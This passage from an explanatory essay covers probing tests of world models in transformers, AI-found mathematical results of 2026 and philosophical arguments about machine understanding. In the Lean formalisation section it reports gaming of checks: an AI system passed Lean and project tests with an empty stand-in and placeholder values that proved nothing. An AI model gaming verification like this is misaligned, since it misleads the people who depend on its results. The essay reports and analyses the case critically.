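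The model still did not compute forces very precisely. Linear probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect, and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The model apparently predicted orbits as Kepler would have, by fitting an ellipse to all the positions it had seen and continuing along the curve.

The last change was to let the model see only the two most recent positions. Two points are too few to fix an ellipse by its shape alone, but with Newton's law they are enough to predict the next one:

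next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between positions. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where gravity at that distance is also 1, with Δt = 0.2. It was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would carry on in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so it arrives at (0.98, 0.20), which is on the circle. The only thing the model has to supply is the pull.

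With this restriction, the probe recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999, while its R² for the ellipse's dimensions dropped to about 0.9. The same architecture can therefore learn either description, depending on how much of the preceding sequence it can use.

The model that computes forces predicts orbits less accurately than the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues found that a longer history gives more accurate orbits, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Every path in the data was an ellipse, so Kepler's description covered all of them, and training that rewards only prediction doesn't favour Newton's law here. Liu and colleagues expect Newton's law to generalise better to situations that the data didn't contain, such as three bodies pulling on one another, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

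Their result also has a narrower basis than the failure it answers. They simulated a single planet around a sun of fixed mass, so the model never had to work out how force depends on mass. They used probes but did not edit the represented forces or run the inductive-bias probe. They also already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions when they chose to show the model exactly two. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to compute forces, but it is weaker evidence that a transformer would learn a law nobody has discovered yet.

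### Why the tests disagree

Networks trained on random games of Othello pass most of these tests and do badly on one.

| Test | What a good result shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next move | The predictions obey the rules | 0.01% illegal |
| Linear probe | Information about the board is present | Up to 99.6% of squares right |
| Editing the board | The network uses that information | Errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10 |
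| Same board, same continuations | The order of earlier moves makes no difference | 98% |
| Inductive-bias probe | New tasks build on the board | 0.70 for same boards, 0.62 for different ones |

The scores in the last row come from another transformer trained on the same kind of game. Vafa and colleagues scaled them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved the scores. The trained model tended to group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves.

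These results are compatible, because a network can represent the board and use it for one purpose without making it easy to use for another. The final layers turn the board into a list of moves. In Othello-GPT, the two-layer probe's error rises from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth. A hundred new examples may be enough to teach a model to use the information most prominent near its output, but not to use the board represented in earlier layers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits another result from Vafa and colleagues, who trained the models on specific questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer that had learned to predict moves benefited from what it had learned about the board, answering correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

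A probe finds the current intersection in the taxi models at least 91% of the time, but the models don't treat two routes to that intersection alike, so something else about the route also influences the next turn. Vafa and colleagues did not edit the models' representation of the intersection, so it is unclear whether, or how much, the models rely on it.

Probe scores are harder to interpret when the quantities are related. Probing the long-history model of Liu and colleagues for the forces gave an R² of 0.9, which might have seemed like evidence of a Newtonian model if nobody had also probed for the ellipse. Both follow from the same positions, so a model that computes one will carry much information about the other. Editing the model's internal representations would be a better test. If changing the represented force altered the predicted path as Newton's law requires, and changing the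 represented ellipse did not, the case for a Newtonian model would be much stronger.

Among these methods, editing gives the best evidence that a model uses a representation, but researchers have to guess what is represented. The same-place test doesn't require access to the model's internals, though both it and the inductive-bias probe require a complete description of the true world. The probe also changes the model it examines. A model that fails the probe did not readily learn from a few examples in the expected way, but the knowledge may still be present in a form that such training doesn't draw on.

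The main Othello, taxi and orbit results all come from models of modest size, each trained on only one kind of sequence. Researchers therefore know the true state at every step, which makes the tests possible. But the results are limited evidence about general language models, which are trained on street directories and physics textbooks as well as directions and measurements. The tests of GPT-4 on puzzles and o3 on forces show that general models can also be inconsistent about a simple world, but both tests were small and the models are no longer current. The effect of the training data seems more likely to carry over to general models. In Othello and in Manhattan, models trained on random behaviour learned the rules much better than models trained only on skilled behaviour, and most of what people write down is closer to skilled behaviour.

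## Mathematical proofs of 2026 that experts did not expect

In the tests with Othello, Manhattan and the planets, researchers knew the right answer before training began. In 2026, language models produced mathematics that nobody had known, including answers to three famous problems. People can check every step of a proof, which they can't do with a move in Go. The three results differ a good deal in what they have taught people.

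### Pairs of points one unit apart

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had settled the unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since each point has four neighbours and each pair belongs to two points.

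Erdős found a better way to use the grid. On a large grid of whole-number points, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the signs and the order can vary. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. The squared distance 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives each point 32 neighbours and so about 16n pairs. Each new prime of this kind (one more than a multiple of 4) doubles the number of neighbours, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid needs many more points. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like

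n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement. The best proven ceiling, which dates from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), so there was plenty of room for him to be wrong.

The model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed number above 0. According to OpenAI, it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter proof, which its nine authors checked, and a personal comment from each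 of them. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, an OpenAI coding tool.

### How the proof works

The proof starts by treating each point (a, b) in Erdős's grid as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers. In the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is at distance 1 from zero, so adding it to any point moves that point by exactly one unit. Other primes that split this way also give steps of length 1.

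The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number fields. A number field is a system of numbers that contains the fractions and some roots of polynomial equations. Its degree is its dimension over the fractions. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Take a field of degree 2f in which one ordinary prime, for example 101, splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors.
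2. From each pair take k factors in total, in any of the k + 1 possible mixtures. This gives (k + 1)^f different products.
3. Not every product corresponds to an actual number in the field. The products fall into h classes, where h is the field's class number, so some class contains at least (k + 1)^f / h of them. Dividing one member of that class by another gives an actual number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives a step of length 1.
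4. Treat the field's numbers, with a suitable common denominator, as a regular lattice of points in 2f dimensions. Keep the points inside a bounded region, and project them onto a plane.

In these fields, a step of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in every coordinate. A point at least one unit inside the boundary of the region therefore keeps all its neighbours. The share of such points shrinks as f grows, because in many dimensions most of a region lies close to its boundary. The proof works because the number of steps grows faster than this share shrinks.

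Crucially, the number of steps and the number of points both grow exponentially with f. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there were 1,000^f points and each had 2^f neighbours on average after the losses at the boundary. The average would then be n^0.1 for every f, so the exponent would not shrink as f grew. The real gain is much smaller.

The argument would fail if h grew fast enough to cancel the gain. Alon and colleagues use the bound h ≤ r^(2f), where r limits how complicated the field is relative to its degree, so they need fields of ever higher degree with the same r. They get these from an infinite class field tower, a sequence of fields that each contain the one before. To show that the tower never ends, they describe its symmetry group with d basic symmetries (generators) and a list of equations between them (relations). Golod and Shafarevich proved that a finite group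 of this kind needs more than d²/4 relations. In the example Alon and colleagues use, d is 5, so a finite group would need more than 6.25 relations. Their group has at most 6, so it is infinite.

### New, borrowed and simplified

Most of these parts already existed. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar sorting into classes for another purpose, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Others had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. According to Alon and colleagues, letting the degree grow without limit is new in this problem, and the key novelty is the two lemmas that turn the fields into points. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of those colleagues, objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite the related work.

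The mathematicians also found that the model's proof was more complicated than necessary. It used many primes, each only once, and had to balance their number against the complexity of the field. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if k is large. The simplified proof is easy to follow but gives an exponent of only 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, partly because the points need enormous denominators. Sawin then tightened every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raising the exponent to 1.014. He also showed that the method can't get past about 1.243 without better basic lemmas.

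| Arrangement or bound | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|
| Points in a row | n − 1 |
| Ordinary square grid | about 2n |
| Erdős's rescaled grid, 1946 | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| OpenAI's model, May 2026 | n^(1 + δ), δ not specified |
| Sawin, May 2026 | n^1.014, up to a constant |
| Proven ceiling, 1984 | a constant times n^(4/3) |

### Why experts had looked elsewhere

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, writes in his comment in Alon and colleagues that to find this proof, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős had always believed, think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's grid to other number fields, and know enough about class field towers. Few people met even the second condition. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

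There was also evidence for the conjecture. OpenAI mentions work showing that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other definitions of distance in the plane, but ordinary distance turned out to be an exception.

Small cases were misleading too. Sawin explains in his comment that the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick another field, keep it fixed and use more and more primes. This gives Erdős's old bound again for every field, so someone who tried the Gaussian integers and then two other fields would have seen no improvement and concluded that the choice of field doesn't matter. The bound improves only when the primes stay fixed and the field's degree grows. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample in a changing family of fields, but he limited their degree because growing degrees are hard to handle and often produce no result.

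Drawing points or running a computer search would hardly have helped. The factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is above 10²¹. The fields in Sawin's proof have a degree of at least 8,192, and his formulas then give sets whose number of points has more than 27,000 digits. Smaller arrangements may also beat the grid, but this construction doesn't produce them.

The mistaken intuition here was mostly about geometry. Experts believed a false conjecture and dismissed an approach that works. Wood thinks the nine of them would have found the counterexample if someone had gathered them a month earlier and asked them to look for one, although nobody had a reason to do so. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He thinks a short list would be enough for this proof, starting with a hint to look for a counterexample. He was relieved that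 the model had not proved the conjecture, which he thinks would have required a major new idea.

This can make the achievement look smaller than it was. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished, and he found the construction intimidating even with the solution in front of him. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. He reports that the model spent most of it looking for counterexamples, went quickly through ideas from many areas, and became methodical once it had found the right one. Written working isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, as Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 showed, but here it suggests that Erdős's belief didn't hold the model back.

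Another model may have been able to do the same. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the problem without internet access and arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's proof after 15 rounds of exploration. This is weaker evidence than the original result, because the system's developers already knew that AI could solve the problem when they chose it.

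### The Jacobian conjecture

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance proof fits both categories. The result that followed in July was at first only a counterexample.

A polynomial in one variable with the same slope everywhere is a straight line, such as 2x + 1, and is easy to reverse. In three variables, a polynomial map sends each point (x, y, z) to another point, and the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. If this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map doesn't flatten or fold space anywhere. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed for any number of variables in 1939, is that another polynomial map can always reverse such a map. Many people claimed proofs, and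 SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that even well-known mathematicians made subtle errors in theirs.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives the two facts that need checking. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and the map can't be reversed because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

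School algebra is enough to check the second fact. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2 and 1 + xy is −1/2. So f₁ is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2), which is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and f₂ is also 0. As *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) points out, people can check the whole refutation by hand, so it doesn't depend on trusting the AI. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) extends the map to more than three dimensions by leaving the additional variables unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

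In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg says the result did not "cause me to update my priors about what AI can and can't do". He argues that we learn almost nothing from a single counterexample except that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but easy for machines. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports his view that proving the conjecture would have been a much bigger achievement. However, the conjecture is false in three dimensions, so no proof was possible there.

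Blumberg is right that the bare formula explains nothing, and a task where candidates are quick to test does suit a machine. But Tao thinks that brute force was very unlikely to find the example. He calculates that for a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Three such polynomials have only 360. The model must have narrowed the search somehow, but it is unclear whether it used an idea that a mathematician would recognise.

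People soon added their own ideas. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation three days later, based on the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangents to a circle pass through any point outside it, and other curves can have more tangents through a single point. A map that sends each position on a tangent line to the corresponding point of the plane merges the positions where tangents cross, because it sends them to the same output. Gao extends this idea to every dimension above two, with as many merging points as one likes, and acknowledges Claude's help with the proofs.

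Others wanted to know how a person could have found the example. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, shows how to reach a counterexample with very elementary mathematics in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use simple properties to derive which terms appear in Alpöge's formula, but they don't explain the coefficients. Mathematicians therefore learned more from the counterexample than Blumberg's remarks suggest, but they had to work out most of it themselves.

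### A proof of 166 pages

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for instance by reaching unlimited speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal system that such a flow can break down in finite time.

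The method was very different from the single attempt that produced the unit distance proof. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first used nearly 100 copies of its model on a related problem about the Euler equations. About 10,000 copies then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 more hours to turn the result into a computer-checkable proof. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

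Experts had expected a solution soon, though not in this way. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem, and OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours about their progress. The result is therefore stronger evidence about speed than about a failure of human intuition about fluids.

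NPR reported on 22 September that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was not written for humans but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI then set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and spread new results, but gave it no say over how fast the company pursues them.

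These comments show that even specialists couldn't quickly extract a useful idea from the proof. Two weeks is a short time to study a long technical proof, though, so it may still contain one. Buckmaster had hoped that deeper insight into the equations would give mathematicians new tools for understanding complicated flows, but knowing only that a flow can break down doesn't provide them.

### The manuscripts of October

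On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results from the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with computer-checkable proofs, and that the company warned the others might contain errors.

One preprint in OpenAI's public collection concerns colouring the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. According to its title, five colours are not enough. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) soon used part of the preprint's argument to prove that, from any n points, one can choose at least about m₁n points with no two one unit apart. Here m₁ is the largest fraction of the plane that a set can fill without containing two points one unit apart.

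According to the acknowledgements, Claude noticed that part of OpenAI's argument applies to a single colour, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof, and an OpenAI model audited the manuscript. One model's proof thus became useful for further mathematics with another model doing much of the reading. Later results that build on an AI proof are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be that people have understood the proof.

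### What a computer can check

The computer-checked proofs are in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Wood warns in Alon and colleagues that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. A checker is useful here because fluent writing does not affect whether it accepts a proof.

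People still have to check the definitions and the statement of the theorem. If someone defined an even number as one that is divisible by 1, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. For the Navier–Stokes proof, experts need to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. This is much less work than checking 166 pages, but a computer can't do it just by applying the rules of logic.

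Lean also lets a writer mark a missing proof with the word "sorry" and continue. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproven statement about prime numbers. Its Lean proof currently consists of "sorry", but people can assume the hypothesis and rigorously formalise everything that would follow from it.

Park describes two attempts to formalise the unit distance proof, one of which failed. *LeanMarathon* (2026), written by the developers of the failed attempt, reports that Lean's library contained almost none of the number theory the proof requires. Their AI system could leave gaps only by marking them with "sorry", and could not assume missing theorems as axioms. It invented an empty stand-in for a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean and the project's automatic tests accepted this, although it proved nothing about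 actual number fields. The run later got stuck because the geometric steps needed actual objects that the stand-in could not supply. The system had passed the tests without doing what they were meant to check, as the evolved oscillator did when it reached the right pulse count without a regular beat.

The second attempt, by a system called Aleph Prover, succeeded, but its formalisation assumes two theorems: the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, which shows that the tower never ends, and a bound on the number of relations. *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (2026), which states these assumptions, builds on the formalisation to obtain a result in computer science and assumes a third theorem, about how often primes split. *Beyond the Library* (2026) assumes the same two theorems as Aleph Prover but takes 14,831 lines of Lean instead of about 33,000.

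Park describes such assumptions as a hundred years of human work taken on trust. This is true, but the trust seems well placed. Both theorems are standard results that number theorists have used for decades, and *Beyond the Library* compared its formal versions with the published ones by hand. A conditional proof of this kind moves the remaining doubt from an AI's new argument to old theorems that many people have examined.

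The gaps in the library may also close quickly. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Claude completed the project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with about fourteen million lines of verified Lean. Nobody is likely to read them all, or needs to in order to understand why the theorem is true, because mathematicians understood its proof long before it was formalised. The machine-checked proof for Navier–Stokes came before mathematicians had that kind of understanding.

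### Correct proofs and understood proofs

Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity. Someone who understands a proof can do things that checking it doesn't require, such as removing unnecessary steps or predicting where the method will fail.

By this standard, people understood the unit distance proof within days. They shortened it, improved its exponent and found a limit to what it can achieve. Sawin also explains in Alon and colleagues why it probably won't settle the related question of how few different distances n points can have. Each useful prime p would improve the count only by a factor of about 1 + 1/p, too little to make up for the growing complexity of the fields. Checking the original proof in Lean could confirm each step but would not provide this explanation.

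Bloom thinks mathematicians now understand discrete geometry somewhat better, because they have learned that number theory can contribute much more to such questions than they suspected. But he expects some disappointment, because the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. The lesson about number theory is more useful than the opening moves that amateur Go players copied from programs without knowing why they were good, since mathematicians can apply it to other problems and say why it might work.

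How much people learn from a proof also depends on how many are willing to study it. Victor Wang, another of the nine, notes that the simplified unit distance argument takes only a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is many times longer, and OpenAI released hundreds of other manuscripts within a month of it.

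## Whether an unforeseen route can amount to understanding

Mathematicians understood the unit distance proof within days, but it is harder to decide whether the model that found it understood anything. Philosophers were arguing about such questions decades before these models existed, and their positions lead to different verdicts on the cases.

### Meaning and the manipulation of symbols

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. His answers look like a native speaker's. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since he runs one by following the rules and still doesn't understand any Chinese.

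Searle's argument doesn't depend on whether a person wrote the rules. Given enough time, he could do a trained network's arithmetic by hand and understand no more than he did before. His argument therefore applies to unforeseen routes as much as to planned ones.

The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, might understand Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that the man would share any understanding his work produced. That isn't obvious if the process in his head is as complex as a Chinese speaker's brain, and neither side has a test that would settle it.

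If machines do not understand, as Searle holds, then the unit distance proof reveals a larger failure of human intuition than if they do. Someone who had never heard of a number field could, with enough paper and enough centuries, carry out the model's calculations and write down a correct disproof of Erdős's conjecture. If nothing in that room understood the proof, then finding it did not require understanding, and people who expected research mathematics to require understanding were wrong. This is the strongest form of the argument from surprising machines. Someone who accepts the reply about the whole system can avoid that conclusion, because the system may have understood the proof.

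In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) make the narrower claim that a model trained on words alone has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve, and such a model sees only the words. In their example, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it knows nothing of bears or sticks. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Bender and colleagues later used the phrase "stochastic parrot" to warn against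 inferring understanding from fluent language alone.

The octopus fails partly because it has overheard so little. A model that has read thousands of accounts of bear attacks can give sensible advice about them without having met a bear. What people say depends on how the world is, so patterns in their words carry information about the world. Othello-GPT, for example, received only the names of moves, yet it built a representation of the board that it uses to predict legal moves.

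Part of the objection still holds. The same lists of symbols could describe lamps switching between two colours on a grid, and the network trained on them would be identical, so nothing in it determines whether its internal patterns stand for discs or lamps. Williams and colleagues distinguish these patterns from their content, or what they stand for, and philosophers still disagree about what determines that content. The difference doesn't matter for predicting Othello moves, because discs and lamps would follow the same rules. Bender and Koller limit their claim to training on form alone, and many current models also learn from pictures or from running code.

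### Lookup tables and termite mounds

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversation test of that length, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. Beckmann and Queloz note that skeptics often picture language models as rough approximations of this machine.

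Nobody could build Block's machine, which would have to store every sensible conversation. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, a conversation of 100 words would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In practice, a system that handles a wide range of new conversations must have a more general method. Block can accept this, because his claim is about what the word "intelligent" means, not what engineers can build. His critics are right that success on new cases is evidence about how a system produces its answers, and this evidence gets stronger as the range of cases outgrows what the system could store.

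The network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to list in a table, so answering all of them correctly would prove little about its method. While it still relied on memorised sums, it worked much like Block's machine.

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett compares termite mounds with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks similar but was built from a plan. He calls the termites' ability "competence without comprehension". He thinks evolution produced such competence long before anything comprehended it, and that comprehension is itself made of many competences and comes in degrees. If he is right, a training process could produce a system with some understanding even though the process itself has none.

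It is hard to say which competences are enough for comprehension. Searle would reply that adding more of them changes nothing, and Dennett offers no threshold. But Dennett's view makes the question about KataGo more specific. If Wu's explanation of the ring attack is right, KataGo has a method of counting that works for most groups of stones. A player who comprehended the method would also know where it fails, notice such a group on the board and correct the count. These are further competences, and the attacks suggest that KataGo mostly lacks them. On Dennett's view, KataGo has part of what makes up comprehension, but not all of it.

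### Levels of understanding in one model

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have created new modes of understanding, suited to different problems than human understanding is. They expect large statistical models to do best on tasks that need a huge amount of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is scarce and causes are clear. This explains how experts could disagree without either side being confused, but it doesn't give a way to check whether a particular model understands.

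Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, each tied to something researchers can look for inside a model. Conceptual understanding is a single internal pattern that unites different appearances of the same thing. For example, one pattern responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to computer code that draws an eye. State-of-the-world understanding links such patterns into facts, or tracks a changing situation as Othello-GPT does. The third level is principled understanding, as in the modular adder.

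Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that a probe can find things a system doesn't represent. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet someone could train a classifier to find them in its numbers. Nobody would say the model understands jet streams. In reply, they point to the linear probes and the board edits in Othello-GPT. They also found that the probe directions for neighbouring squares are close together, roughly reproducing the grid. This last point is weaker, because Li and colleagues had seen a fainter grid even with probes trained on random data, so the probing method itself may produce some of it.

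These levels describe parts of a model, which don't always control its answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. Researchers have found a circuit for syllogisms that handles logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content can override it. Such a model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an argument about fruit, though the conclusion follows in both. When researchers removed the weights that matter only for a few specific inputs, a model got worse at reciting texts and answering from memory but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

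People use rules of thumb too, but Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They also separate "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed, from "fluid" understanding, which finds a new principle on the spot. For fluid understanding they cite ARC-AGI, puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and they say these are usually harder for language models than for people. That evidence is now out of date. ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. On the third version, where people can solve every environment, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with its standard set-up.

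### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues test whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. They represent a person's or model's interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives each example x the value 1 if the interpretation counts it as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. A "keystone" is a smallest set S of questions such that a person can get every question right only if they have the correct interpretation. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it that way and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so asking for the definition exposes it.

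A model has potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The model passes a test that would prove a person understood the concept, but still has the concept wrong. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concept correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. When judging whether an example fits the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The researchers report this rate as 0.55 because they double it so that guessing would score 1.

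To see whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, the researchers also had each model judge examples it had produced. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini's in fewer than 2%. Yet when o3-mini graded its own answers to new questions it had written, its grades were wrong about a third of the time, so consistency on one task evidently doesn't carry over to another.

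A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because a keystone is defined by what people can do, and without testing people, nobody knows whether a correct definition is one. The reply also halves all the reported rates, but the study describes doubling the rate only for the task of judging examples, so the two figures of 40% should stand. Its author still accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

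Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address the worry about definitions by also requiring several correct uses of the concept before counting the test as passed, but this helped only modestly. They then required ten more correct answers in a row, which is very strict. A model that gets each question right 73% of the time, independently, will get ten in a row right in only 4% of attempts. A student who is right 95% of the time would do so in 60% of attempts.

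The models in that study are old, but newer ones show related gaps. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers removed essential parts from definitions and asked models whether the results were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a definition of "demand paging", a way of managing computer memory, that lacked a crucial condition. Its written reasoning included the missing condition, so it seems to have filled it in without noticing. In 78 cases, two reasoning models accepted a damaged definition that at least one simpler model rejected. An expert reading quickly might make the same mistake because she knows what the definition should contain.

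A larger gap appears in tests about other people's beliefs. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed tin with mouldy contents, a model may correctly identify that she is unaware of the mould and still predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one set of such questions, a Llama model was right about what people knew 99.4% of the time, but about what they would do, or whether it was reasonable, only 27.5% of the time. On another set, a Qwen model did better at applying its knowledge than at stating it. Suitable interventions can partly close the gap, so at least some of the competence was already there.

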